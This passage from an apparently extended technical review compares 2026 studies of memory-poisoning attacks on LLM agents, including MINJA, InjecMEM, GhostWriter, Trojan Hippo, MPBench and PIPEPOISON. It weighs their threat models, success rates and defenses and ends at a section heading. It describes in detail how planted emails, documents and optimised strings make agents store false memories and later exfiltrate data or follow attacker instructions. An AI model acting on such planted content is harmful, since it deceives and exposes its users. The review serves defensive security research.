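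An attacker who has hijacked a user's account could still gain something by poisoning the agent's memory. The false entry may remain after the victim changes the password, and it can mislead the victim, which reading their data can't do. For example, it could lead a clinician to see the wrong prescription a week later. A fair measure of severity counts only the damage that poisoning adds to that of the hijacking.

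One campaign against a shared memory can also reach everyone who asks about patient A, whereas with separate memories the attacker has to break into each victim's account.

Dong and colleagues didn't test the hijacking version, in which the victim's own memory might well contain earlier, correct records about the same patient that would compete with the false ones. The paper's closing impact statement recommends memory isolation and strong user authentication. This is sensible advice, but it is somewhat inconsistent with the claim that attackers can get around isolation.

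### InjecMEM uses one message and a known language model

Tian and colleagues' single message has two parts. The first, which they call the anchor, lists keywords and common questions from a broad subject such as health. It makes the memory system file the message under that subject and find it when somebody later asks a health question. The second part is a string of mostly meaningless text that pushes the language model towards one fixed output. Tian and colleagues search for a string c that makes this quantity as small as possible:

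L(c) = E₍ᵢ,ₚ₎[−log P(y | Cᵢ,ₚ(c))]

Here y is the output the attacker wants, Cᵢ,ₚ(c) is the i-th practice prompt with the string inserted at position p, and P is the probability the model gives y. E is an average over many prompts and positions. The attacker needs this average because nobody can predict which other memories will surround the string when the agent retrieves it. In the tests, a string tuned on a single prompt never worked, and neither did a plain instruction to ignore everything else.

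The attacker needs the language model's weights to find the string. Tian and colleagues treat the memory system as a black box but give the attacker white-box access to the model, to study the memory without other sources of uncertainty. The reported success depends heavily on this access, since the unoptimised instruction failed every time.

A string tuned on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, worked on that model in 78.4% of cases once the agent had retrieved it. It worked almost as well on a version of the same model with light additional training, but never on the 3- and 14-billion versions. Tuning on two sizes at once raised the rates on those versions to 36.8% and 64.2%.

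A string tuned jointly on Qwen and Mistral models failed completely on Llama. The attacker could get round this by joining three separately tuned strings, one for each model family, which worked in 66.3% to 78.2% of cases. This attack is practical against an agent built on a well-known open model. Tian and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on a closed commercial model, where an attacker couldn't tune the string in this way.

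The attacker also has to know how the agent lays out its prompts. Tian and colleagues first found the layout by sending a request that made the agent repeat part of its prompt. "One interaction" therefore counts the poisoning but not this preparation, although an attacker could do the preparation on a private copy of the memory software if it were public.

Most of the tests used MemoryOS, a research system that groups past conversations by topic, with conversations on 19 subjects already in memory. The system retrieved the false entry for 61.4% of first questions on the target subject, 42.6% of the first ten and 35.4% of the first fifty. The overall retrieval rate of 46.5% is the mean of these three figures, and InjecMEM's end-to-end success rate of 35.6% is based on it. If the model had followed the retrieved entry equally often throughout, end-to-end success would have been about 47% for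 the first question and 27% over the first fifty.

End-to-end success was 18.1% on MemGPT, another memory system. Tian and colleagues reused the string they had tuned for MemoryOS, and MemGPT arranges retrieved memories differently.

The tests favoured the attacker in one way: after the attack, the researchers added only background conversations on other subjects, so no new material on the target subject competed with the false entry. But the attack also worked when they filled the memory with real conversations from a public dataset, with end-to-end success rates of 46.0% for the first health question and 40.7% for the first finance question.

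Tian and colleagues chose an abusive refusal to answer as the target output because it couldn't be used to cause serious harm. Such a refusal makes success easy to measure, but any user would notice it. Getting a model to give believable bad advice is a different task, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for that.

InjecMEM's threat model is unclear about the victim. Tian and colleagues say that "benign users" later ask about the subject, and their only stated assumption about the agent is that it logs interactions and retrieves memories by query. But one person's message can reach another only if the two also share a memory store. Tian and colleagues also suggest a route in which a compromised tool returns an email containing the message and the agent saves it to the victim's own memory. This would work with separate memories, but the attacker would need control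 of a tool or access to the content it returns. The reported success rates come from messages sent directly to the agent.

### MemPoison targets systems that select and rewrite

MINJA and InjecMEM rely on the memory keeping much of the original text. Wang and colleagues designed MemPoison for systems that save only selected facts, usually reworded. A separate paper from July 2026, subtitled *Uncovering Persistent Memory Threats and Structural Blind Spots in LLM Agents*, also uses the name MemPoison.

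A memory system that selects and rewrites what it stores may drop a trigger, separate it from the false information, or reword it so that it no longer matches the victim's query. MemPoison's attacker keeps the trigger and the false information together by writing them into one sentence in which each depends on the other. To prevent rewording, the attacker chooses a trigger that looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to leave names unchanged when they summarise.

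The trigger must also help the system find the entry. As in AgentPoison, Wang and colleagues choose a trigger that makes the sentences containing it lie close together in embedding space and far from ordinary texts. Their search stops moving these sentences away once each is at least a set distance from the centre of every cluster of ordinary texts, whereas AgentPoison's search has no such limit.

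Wang and colleagues tested personal, medical and financial agents, each with 2,000 legitimate entries already in memory. The attacker normally added one poisoned entry in one turn of conversation. They also ran MINJA in the same setting. The table gives the range of success rates across the three agents, measured on queries that met each attack's activation condition.

| Memory system | MINJA | MemPoison |
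|---|---|---|
| Plain store that keeps the text unchanged | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 3–14% | 91–95% |

Selective storage clearly reduced MINJA's success in some cases. For the personal agent, its success rate fell from 45% with the plain store, which kept everything, to 3% with LangMem or Mem0. Wang and colleagues explain that these systems discard parts of MINJA's reasoning or split it between entries. But even with the plain store, MINJA did far worse than in its original tests. Much of that shortfall probably comes from putting a single poisoned entry among 2,000 legitimate ones, whereas Dong and colleagues had used a long campaign against a nearly empty memory.

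MemPoison's reported results depend on the victim's query containing the trigger. When Wang and colleagues planted the false information without a trigger, the three selective systems stored it in 87% to 100% of attempts, but later queries never retrieved it. Unlike AgentPoison, the attack doesn't require access to the memory store, but it keeps AgentPoison's other demanding condition, that the victim's query contain the trigger.

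Wang and colleagues describe two situations, which differ in whose memory the attacker poisons. In the first, an assistant keeps one common memory for a workplace channel, and any member (or anyone using a member's account) can plant an entry that later affects colleagues. This is the clearest case for an attacker with ordinary user access, because members are meant to add to what the assistant knows. In the second, each user has a separate memory, so the attacker has to hide the text in a document, web page or email that the victim's agent processes. This attack relies on content access.

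Their test on Hermes, the open-source agent, fits neither situation because the same user was both attacker and victim. The researchers presented harmful medical advice as the user's own preference, opened a new session and sent the queries containing the trigger themselves. The test shows a working agent can store and repeat the advice. However, Hermes loads its saved memory at the start of every session, as Dash and colleagues noted, so the trigger may not have been needed for retrieval.

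Results in that test varied widely by model. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-k2.5, 71% with GPT-5.4, and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6, which stored the advice in only 20% of attempts. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions and separate memory software decided what to save, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may protect an agent better when the model decides what to remember than when it reads what is already in memory. However, harmful medical advice is relatively easy for a model to recognise, and a false email address for a colleague might be harder to detect.

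## Experiments in which the attacker only supplies content the agent reads

If an assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, an attacker can't access another user's memory by talking to the assistant from his own account, but he can still send that user an email that the assistant may read. Much of the 2026 research on memory poisoning therefore studies attackers with content access, who only place text where the agent will read it.

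In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) assume that the user is trustworthy and that outsiders can't read or edit the memory store. They exclude malicious users and direct edits because they consider both less realistic. Torres and colleagues raise a similar objection to AgentPoison and MINJA, arguing that someone without access to the store would need the victim's credentials.

The attacker is also absent when the poisoned entry takes effect. In Trojan Hippo, the attacker sends an email and learns nothing more unless stolen data arrives, whereas the attacker in MINJA reads every answer and can try again.

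Whether this attacker is more realistic depends on the product. The assumptions fit a personal assistant, whose owner has no reason to sabotage it. They fit less well when one assistant serves a workplace channel, because a dishonest colleague could tell it something false directly. Dash and colleagues exclude shared memory and attackers who are users, describing both as stronger threat models, so their benchmark has no results for a shared workplace assistant.

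### GhostWriter and the assistant that stores its mail

Torres and colleagues published GhostWriter, an attack on an office assistant, in July 2026. They tested it on five memory agents: A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS. None was designed as an office assistant, so the researchers wrapped each in software that gave it simulated email and calendar tools. Each agent ran on four language models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

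The agents began with memories of a simulated working week, built from 32 emails and calendar events. The researchers delivered one malicious email or invitation, then made one ordinary request of the kind the attacker had planned for. They ran 16 such scenarios five times each, restoring the clean memory for each scenario. On average, the malicious content reached memory in about 98% of attempts, and the activation rate (how often the agent did what the attacker wanted) was about 60%.

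Automatic storage explains most of the first figure. The assistant writes a memory of every message, so the attacker only needs the payload to survive the agent's summarising. All the agents stored the payload every time except Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the text before saving it.

A comparison in the same paper supports this explanation. The researchers also sent the agents a standard payload from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks meant to work within a single session. The payload wasn't written to target memory, but it entered memory at rates very similar to GhostWriter's. GhostWriter's wording made a difference after that stage. The AgentDojo text influenced at most 16.7% of subsequent requests, partly because the agents seldom retrieved it.

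The injection rate also fell when a filter controlled what was saved from the inbox to memory. A-MAC, which judges whether a memory will be useful and has no security purpose, reduced the rate to 84% on average and 54% in the best case. The strictest filter that Torres and colleagues designed reduced it to 15% with three of the models, but with Llama the rate was still 77%. They tested these filters only against attackers who didn't know about them.

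The 60% is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define its denominator. Counting only successful injections would make little difference, since 60% of 98% is about 59%, but counting only retrieved entries could matter more. The description of the experiment refers to activation after retrieval, which suggests that only retrieved entries count. However, the researchers attribute the AgentDojo text's low activation partly to low retrieval, which makes sense only if entries that the agent never retrieved count as failures.

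With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the agents retrieved about 94% of the entries. A 60% activation rate would mean end-to-end success of 60% if the rate covers all entries, and about 55% if it covers only retrieved entries. Retrieval fell as low as 57% in one combination with Gemini, where a 60% activation rate among retrieved entries would mean end-to-end success of only about a third.

Activation also varied between agents. ExpeL had the lowest rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to ExpeL treating memories as examples of earlier work rather than as facts. MemoryOS running on Llama had a rate of only 42%, mainly because it struggled to carry out the requested tasks at all.

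The researchers wrote each malicious message in two styles. The first gives an order, such as to copy a certain address on all client email. The second politely introduces a new colleague who handles records and asks the reader to keep her in the loop. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injection flagged 85% of the orders but only 6% of the polite versions. Dash and colleagues used the same detection method with a different model and found a smaller gap. That model caught 84% of payloads with recognisable commands or other detectable patterns and 43% of those without.

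The polite messages were, however, much less effective at getting agents to exceed limits the user had set, such as never sending email without review. The agents tended to treat these messages as optional guidance.

The results don't separate insiders from outsiders, although the threat model includes both. The published example of a malicious email comes from a supplier and discusses changes to how proposals are sent for a named client. Torres and colleagues count suppliers as insiders, and a stranger might not know which client to name. The headline rates are therefore better evidence about a well-informed attacker than about a stranger.

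### False memories about the user

GhostWriter plants claims about the office. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied the planting of false memories about the user, which they call sleeper memory poisoning. For example, an assistant might falsely remember that its user prefers a particular brand of drink, or always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. The attacker hides the payload in a document that the user gives to the assistant as part of an ordinary request.

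The attacker uses a template that can carry any false memory and fit into any document. To find one, the attacker has a language model generate templates and test them on sample documents, while a second model explains why some fail. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's assistant for this, but does need a practice system to see what gets saved.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 500 false memories meant to change how the assistant talks or what it recommends, and 200 meant to change what it does with tools. In one arrangement, the assistant's own model selected what to save by calling a memory tool, while in the other, a separate memory manager monitored the conversation and made the selection. The table gives the injection rates.

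| Model | Behaviour, model saves | Behaviour, separate manager | Tool use, model saves | Tool use, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

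The separate manager saved fewer false memories with every model. Wang and colleagues found the reverse when they gave harmful medical advice to Claude Opus 4.6. The source of the text may explain the difference. Their test presented the advice as the user's preference, which memory software is supposed to save, whereas here the false memory was placed in a document. Neither study compared the two sources directly.

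The attacker's skill mattered much more with some models than with others. A simpler attack, which put the false memory in a made-up user review, worked on GPT-5.5 in 4.2% of the behaviour tests where the model did the saving, while the optimised template worked in 99.8%. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the rates were 79.0% and 96.2%. In this setup, an amateur would therefore probably fail against GPT-5.5 but succeed against DeepSeek.

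The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when Pulipaka and colleagues ran it in a setup modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, which present documents and memory tools differently. Claude stayed fairly resistant to the tool-use memories even in more permissive setups, which the researchers take as a sign that its safety training also helps.

To test later behaviour, the researchers put successfully planted memories in a store with harmless ones and opened new sessions. They used balanced samples for all models, so even a model that rarely saved false memories was tested with many of them. When the new request was on a related subject, the system retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time. The assistants then followed it in 42% to 85% of the behaviour tests and 60% to 89% of the tool-use tests. The paper's introduction calls the 60% to 89% range a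 retrieval rate, but the abstract and results table show that it is the rate at which the assistants used the memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues also report that end-to-end success for related requests ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% for behaviour and from 3.0% to 66.0% for tool use. These figures appear to apply when the model itself saves the memories, because Sonnet 4.6 saved only 13.6% of the behaviour memories under a separate manager and couldn't have reached 41% that way. The 3.0% for tool use is also consistent with Sonnet 4.6, which saved very few of those memories.

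The researchers then tried some of the attacks by hand on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi saved it in 22 of 25. This confirms that the weakness exists outside the laboratory, but the researchers had picked attacks that had already succeeded, so an attacker shouldn't expect to succeed this often. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rejected most of the tool-use memories. The check ended once the assistant had saved the memory, so it didn't test whether the memory affected what the assistant did later.

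### Waiting for the user to mention something private

The attacks described so far work only if a later request is on a fairly specific subject. Trojan Hippo, by Piet and colleagues, uses a much broader condition. It plants an instruction for an email assistant to send the attacker the user's message whenever the user discusses a sensitive topic, such as tax or health. Security researchers had already shown similar attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini, but had not systematically measured them across different kinds of memory.

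The researchers tested four memory designs. The first is a list of notes that the model edits with a tool, and the second is Mem0. The third cuts past conversations into chunks and searches them. The fourth keeps the conversation history in the context window and drops the oldest text when the window is full. It has no separate store, but it carries text between sessions in much the same way.

For each topic and memory design, an automated search rewrote the malicious email until it worked in a practice case. The researchers then tested each final email on four new cases. With five topics, this made 20 cases per design. The table gives the share of these cases in which the assistant sent out the user's information 100 harmless sessions after the malicious email.

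| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, with emails tuned for GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of notes edited by the model | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable chunks of conversation | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| History kept in the context window | 100% | 60% | 35% |
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |

The last two columns show how much less often the attack can succeed when the attacker has tuned it on a different model from the one the agent uses. On Mem0, emails tuned for GPT-5-mini worked in 85% of cases on that model and in none on GPT-5. Piet and colleagues expect that emails tuned for GPT-5 would do considerably better, but they didn't test this because of the cost. GPT-5 may also be better at resisting the instructions in these emails, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

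The attacker in these tests knows the assistant's system prompt, memory design and tools, but not the model's weights. The researchers defend this assumption as a standard worst case, and add that an attacker could build a similar agent and probe it. Torres and colleagues give their attacker no such knowledge, so the two studies test different attackers even though both rely on a single email.

Lasting through 100 sessions may be less demanding than it sounds, because with the history design the malicious email could still be in the context window if the sessions were short. Success also depended heavily on what else the memory contained. When Piet and colleagues shuffled the order of the 100 sessions 20 times, the history design leaked the information in every test case for 14 of the orderings and in far fewer for the other six. The standard deviation was 33 percentage points for that design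 and 43 for the searchable chunks.

Storing only the user's own messages cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 10% on the three designs where the researchers could apply that rule. The attacker's text normally reaches memory through tool output or the assistant's replies, and the rule excludes both. But the assistant then can't remember its own earlier answers, such as a study plan it drew up for the user.

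### MPBench and the routes into memory

The 98% injection rate for GhostWriter comes from assistants that routinely store their mail. MPBench, which Dash and colleagues published in June 2026, tests agents that are more selective about what they save. Its 3,240 test cases cover four write channels, the events that can prompt an agent to save something.

The researchers tested OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Each end-to-end figure in the table is the share of payloads that reached memory multiplied by the share of those that influenced a later session. These figures apply only if the agent reads the payload and later gets a related request.

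| Write channel and payload | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: end to end | Hermes: stored | Hermes: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: direct command | 18.3% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 36.8% |
| Instruction: command that waits for the user to agree | 67.9% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Summary: repeated claim | 45.1% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 59.5% |
| Standing policy: false fact | 8.3% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 27.2% |
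| Standing policy: false record of a past task | 31.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| Reusable procedure: rigged task | Not supported | Not supported | 58.3% | 36.0% |

The false facts are the closest match to GhostWriter's polite emails because they contain no command and look like ordinary information. OpenClaw stored 8.3% of them. An attacker who sends this kind of message can therefore be almost certain to get it stored by one agent but likely to fail with another.

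Both agents ran on the same model, so the gap between them comes from their software. Hermes has a looser policy on what to keep, and it summarises its memory once it passes 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile text easily reaches. Hermes also always keeps its saved memory in the model's context, whereas OpenClaw retrieves saved memory only when the model runs a search.

The command that waits for the user relies on an extra assumption. The attacker's text tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common affirmative reply, and the user then gives one during the task. Users often say yes to their assistants, but this attack works only if they give a matching reply in the session where the agent reads the attacker's text.

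To poison memory through the summary channel, the attacker repeats a claim in several places or wordings, and the model treats the repetition as a sign of importance. The attacker may also adjust the length of the text so that the agent runs short of space and starts summarising while the claim is still in its context. Choosing the length requires some knowledge of the agent's limits, which Dash and colleagues say an attacker can infer from outside.

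MPBench simplifies how malicious text reaches the agent. For email, web browsing and the workplace messaging service Slack, the researchers pasted the text next to the user's request, labeled it as external data and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. This warning probably made the agents more careful. On the other hand, the agents didn't have to find the text, and there wasn't a page full of other material that could have distracted them from it.

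### Practising on a substitute memory

An attacker who sends one email and gets no reply can't improve it by trial and error on the victim. In September 2026, Zang and colleagues showed with their PIPEPOISON attack how well practice on a substitute can make up for this. The attacker generates 1,000 harmless memories on the general subject of the expected request, loads them into a private copy of an open-source agent, and tests drafts of the malicious text on that copy.

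Each test produces three scores between 0 and 1. Here w measures how well the draft's meaning survived writing, r whether the agent retrieved the resulting entry, and u how far the entry moved the agent's behaviour towards the attacker's objective. The program turns the scores into three losses:

ℓ_w = 1 − w

ℓ_r = w(1 − r)

ℓ_u = w·r·(1 − u)

The program then revises the part of the text causing the largest loss. Suppose the agent does not reliably save a draft to memory (w = 0.4) and never retrieves it (r = 0). The writing loss is 0.6 and the retrieval loss is 0.4, so the program works on getting the draft saved first. Once w reaches 0.9, the losses become 0.1 and 0.9, and the program turns to retrieval. This order avoids work on making an entry easy to find before the agent reliably saves it.

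Zang and colleagues tested the finished texts on 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, using 300 tasks. The victim's memory held 1,000 legitimate entries, including the correct answers to the questions the attacker targeted. When the practice copy matched the victim's system, the attack succeeded end to end in 73.4% of cases. Without poisoning, the agents gave the attacker's preferred result in only 0.35% of cases, so ordinary error explains almost none of the attack's success.

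The attacker doesn't need to guess the victim's system exactly. Texts practiced on three varied systems worked in 58% to 64% of cases on victims whose agent software and models were both absent from the practice set. Practice was also short, averaging 4.6 rounds of revision when the practice system matched the victim's and 27.8 in the hardest transfer setting.

Attackers still benefit from knowing exactly which system they are targeting. When the researchers made the program keep revising its text until it reached higher scores, success on a matching system rose from 73% to 91%. On other systems, success fell from 67–69% to 46–58%, because the text had become too closely fitted to the practice copy. An attacker targeting one company's known assistant would therefore do well to keep revising for longer than one posting text for any agent that happens to read it.

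Adding legitimate entries to the victim's memory weakened the attack only slowly. With 3,000 entries, it still succeeded in 59–69% of cases. Competition from other items in the tool result had a larger effect. As the number of returned items rose from one to ten, the success rate fell from 71–76% to 47–52%.

### Zombie Agents and the re-tests

*Zombie Agents*, a paper from February 2026, had already examined agents that search the web and save instructions from malicious pages. Torres and colleagues object that the attack works on an agent with searchable memory only if the agent stores the same payload hundreds of times, and that simple removal of duplicates would defeat it.

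If the objection is right, the attack works only on agents that save every copy of what they read. Repetition alone is plausible, since an attacker can restate a claim within a page or across several pages, as in MPBench's summary attack. But that attack repeats a claim to get it into memory and doesn't depend on hundreds of stored copies. A system that merges similar entries would remove much of the advantage of having many copies, even if their wording differed slightly.

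Zang and colleagues included their own adaptation of the Zombie Agents attack in their comparison. They delivered each attack's text once, in a tool result with three items, and the adaptation was fairly weak in that setting. Because the text was delivered only once, the comparison doesn't show how much the original attack depends on repetition.

| Attack, as adapted by Zang and colleagues | Malicious content stored | Some resulting entry retrieved | End-to-end success |
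|---|---|---|---|
| Zombie Agents | 23.1% | 61.4% | 18.7% |
| GhostWriter | 41.8% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| Sleeper memory poisoning | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% |
| PIPEPOISON | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |

The retrieval column counts any entry that came from the attacker's text, even if the harmful part was lost, so the columns don't multiply.

The results for the older attacks come from a competing team, which had less reason to tune those attacks than its own. Even so, GhostWriter did strikingly worse than before, reaching memory in only 34% to 38% of attempts on Mem0, one of the systems that Torres and colleagues also used. The later study used different models and stricter competition, and it delivered the text through a tool result instead of an inbox that the agent files automatically. The change in delivery probably explains much of the drop, since even the untuned AgentDojo text had easily entered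 memory in the original experiment.

### What these attackers still need

An attacker with content access needs no password or shared memory, but the reported success rates rest on several other assumptions. The first is that the agent reads the malicious content, which all of these studies, like MemoryDojo, arrange in advance. In practice, the rates apply only after someone has persuaded the user to open a malicious document with the assistant or has got a malicious web page into the search results.

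The agent must then store the content without checking with the user. None of the main tests lets the user review and refuse a proposed memory. In GhostWriter, the assistant works while the user is away, so it can't ask for approval. A confirmation step might stop an instruction to send files to an unfamiliar server, but the user could easily approve a polite note about a new colleague, especially if they approve such requests several times a day.

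The user also has to make a suitable request later. When Pulipaka and colleagues followed a false memory with requests on unrelated subjects, end-to-end success was at most 1% for behaviour and 5% for tool use. Trojan Hippo's attacker is more likely to get a suitable request, since many people who confide in an assistant will eventually mention money or health.

Finally, the agent needs tools that can do harm without the user's approval. The attack in Trojan Hippo works only because the assistant can both read email from strangers and send email itself. Piet and colleagues tested a rule that blocks sending in any session where the agent has read the inbox or retrieved a memory that came from such a session. The attack's success rate fell to 0% for every memory design and both models. But the rule also stopped the assistant from reading an email and replying to it, which is much of what people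 want an email assistant for.

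## Tests that vary the state and design of the memory

Some of the highest success rates so far come from tests in which the memory was empty or nearly empty when the attack began. A working agent usually has a populated memory, where a poisoned entry must compete with legitimate ones for the few spots in the agent's prompt. Several groups have measured this competition by varying the memory while keeping the attacker's access roughly fixed.

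### MINJA with more legitimate entries

Dong and colleagues tested their MINJA attack this way, keeping the number of attack queries the same and varying the number of harmless queries from other users between 25 and 100. The table gives the attack's success rate for each dataset, averaged over three victim-target pairs.

| What the attacker changes | 25 harmless queries | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
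| The patient (MIMIC-III) | 68.9% | 61.1% | 44.4% | 31.1% |
| The drug (eICU) | 95.6% | 87.8% | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| The product (Webshop) | 98.9% | 97.8% | 96.7% | 97.8% |

The researchers suggest that the patient attack weakened because questions in MIMIC-III are short and similarly structured across patients. A clinician's question about patient A therefore resembles the harmless questions about other patients, which crowd out the false records. The name of a drug or product is probably more useful for finding matching records than a patient number, which would explain why the other two attacks remained effective. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

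The test was fairly easy even with 100 harmless queries, because about 75 of the 179 records in memory after a campaign against a patient (42%) came from the attacker. None of the harmless queries mentioned the victim, patient A, so memory held no correct records about that patient to compete with the false ones. Dong and colleagues write that the injection rate stayed above 90% throughout, but their results show 82.2% for the patient data with 100 harmless queries.

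Earlier attacks can also make a later one less successful. When the memory already held records from a campaign against a different patient, MINJA's success rate on one pair of patients fell from 50% to 30%. On one pair of drugs, it fell from 86.7% to 70%.

### How entries compete for retrieval

Suppose an agent's memory holds three legitimate entries and two false ones. A clinician asks, "What is the weight of patient A?", and the agent retrieves the three stored questions closest to this one by edit distance, which is the number of single characters it takes to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other.

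| Stored question | Entry | Edit distance from the new question |
|---|---|---|
| What is the height of patient A? | Legitimate | 1 |
| What is the weight of patient C? | Legitimate | 1 |
| What is the age of patient A? | Legitimate | 5 |
| What is the weight of patient A? A's data is now under B. | False | 25 |
| What is the height of patient A? A's data is now under B. | False | 26 |

The agent retrieves the three legitimate entries and never sees the false ones. If it retrieved five entries, it would also see the false ones. If the memory had been empty before the attack, it would see only the false ones. The entry about patient C illustrates the problem with MIMIC-III, because it concerns the wrong patient but differs from the new question by one character.

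The attacker can still succeed by finishing MINJA's shortening procedure. Once the agent has saved the plain question about A's weight with an answer based on B's data, that record has an edit distance of 0 and ranks first.

An agent that retrieves k entries will retrieve a poisoned one only if fewer than k others rank above it. If the memory holds N legitimate entries and a share r of them outrank the poisoned one for a given query, the condition is roughly N·r < k. Three entries about the same patient may therefore be enough to hide the false record, even when a thousand on unrelated subjects might not be.

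### The re-test with correct records about the victim

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested MINJA against a memory that contained correct records about the victim. They attacked the hospital-records agent using one pair of patients and one test question, about the length of the victim's last stay in intensive care. They generated 50 wordings of the false claim that one patient's data had moved to the other patient's number, and repeated the attack with each.

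In the baseline, the memory was empty, the attacker sent two queries, and the agent retrieved at most three entries. The researchers then added six entries before the attack. Four were general health questions, and two were questions about the victim that the agent had answered correctly.

| Memory before the attack | Attack queries | Entries retrieved | Success, GPT-4o-mini | Success, Llama-3.1-8B |
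|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | Up to 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six entries | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six entries | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six entries | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six entries | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six entries in memory almost stopped the attack, and doubling the number of attack queries didn't make it effective again. Sunil and colleagues attribute this to the agent ranking entries by edit distance. The clean test question doesn't contain the target's number, so entries that mention only the victim rank above the attacker's.

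Retrieving ten entries restored much of the attack's success, but ten may have been the entire memory. The six earlier entries and four attack queries would make ten if the researchers reset the memory before each trial, though they appear to have let it accumulate in some of the Llama tests. If the whole memory was retrieved, every false record reached the prompt, yet the attack on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded only 38% of the time, compared with 62% when the memory started empty. Correct examples therefore seem able both to keep false records out of the prompt and to make the model less likely to follow the ones that get in.

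### How far the re-test generalises

The experiment is good evidence that a few relevant entries can defeat a short attack. It is weaker evidence about MINJA as Dong and colleagues designed it, because their campaigns took 60 to 90 messages and this one took two or four. In the example Sunil and colleagues publish, both attack queries still contain the false claim when the test question arrives, so the attacker never finishes shortening them.

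This omission matters more with edit distance, which penalises every extra character. An embedding model might place the attacker's longer question close to the victim's because both concern the same patient. Dong and colleagues used embeddings, and their attack on the hospital agent worked about equally well with each of six embedding models.

The re-test also used only one pair of patients, which is a narrow basis for a general estimate because success in the original patient tests varied widely between pairs. It had no condition with six unrelated entries, so it can't separate the effect of having more entries from the effect of having correct entries about the victim. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

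These results need some caution because Sunil and colleagues don't say how many trials each percentage is based on, and 6.67% is not a possible result from 50 trials. They also seem to use "injection success rate" to mean different things for the two models. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate fell to 26.67% when the six entries were present, which they explain by the search no longer selecting the malicious records. For Llama, it stayed near 100% while the attack failed completely, and they describe it as the rate at which the memory accepted the malicious records.

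They also argue, without testing it, that the attack would be very difficult in real healthcare systems because these hold millions of records. But the agent searches its memory of past questions, not the hospital's database, and that memory grows only as staff use the agent. A patient admitted yesterday may have no earlier entries. Large numbers of questions about other patients would hinder the attack only if they resembled the victim's question more closely than the false records did.

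Sunil and colleagues also tried filtering new memory entries by giving each candidate a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the filter rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, and left the memory empty. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, of which 54 were malicious, and gave every one of them full trust. The score also uses the correct answers from the test dataset, which a hospital wouldn't have.

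### Memories with thousands of entries

When Wang and colleagues ran MINJA against 2,000 legitimate entries, it failed mostly at retrieval. In the plain store, the poisoned entry was the top search result for 45% of the personal agent's test queries, 36% of the financial agent's and 6% of the medical agent's. The agents usually followed the entry when it ranked first.

As a side effect, the attack lowered the personal agent's accuracy on unrelated questions from 93% to 46% in the plain store, because those questions sometimes retrieved the poisoned text. An operator would probably notice a drop that large.

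An attacker who can rely on a trigger is in a much better position. Wang and colleagues increased the number of legitimate entries from 1,000 to 7,000, and their poisoned entry remained the top result for more than 95% of queries containing its trigger. For such queries, r stays close to zero, so a large memory gives little protection.

Changing how the memory saves text reduced AgentPoison's success rate more than filling the memory did. Wang and colleagues adapted the attack so that the attacker planted the record through conversation. The adapted attack succeeded in 43% to 72% of tests on the plain store but in at most 2% on LangMem and Mem0, which select and rewrite what they save.

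The number of entries in memory can be a poor guide to how much competition a poisoned entry faces. Gao, Xia and colleagues, whose July 2026 paper shares the name MemPoison with Wang and colleagues' attack, loaded Mem0 and MemGPT with up to 500 earlier records. The overall corruption rate was still 38.6% to 44.4% with 500 records, but they had excluded records that closely resembled the target case, and only about a tenth of the rest came from the same domain. The search method made a large difference. With Mem0, the rate was about 21% when the system searched by embeddings alone and roughly twice that when it also matched keywords.

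Re-tests of the same attack can give different results even when both use populated memories. Zang and colleagues found that MINJA succeeded in 40% to 53% of cases on Mem0 with 1,000 legitimate entries, while Wang and colleagues found 3% to 14% with 2,000. Memory size is unlikely to explain most of this gap. Zang and colleagues delivered their version of the attack text through a tool result, while Wang and colleagues planted theirs through conversation. The two groups also used different tasks, so success rates for MINJA on Mem0 are hard to interpret without knowing the task and how the text was delivered.

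### MemoryDojo and a long history of other conversations

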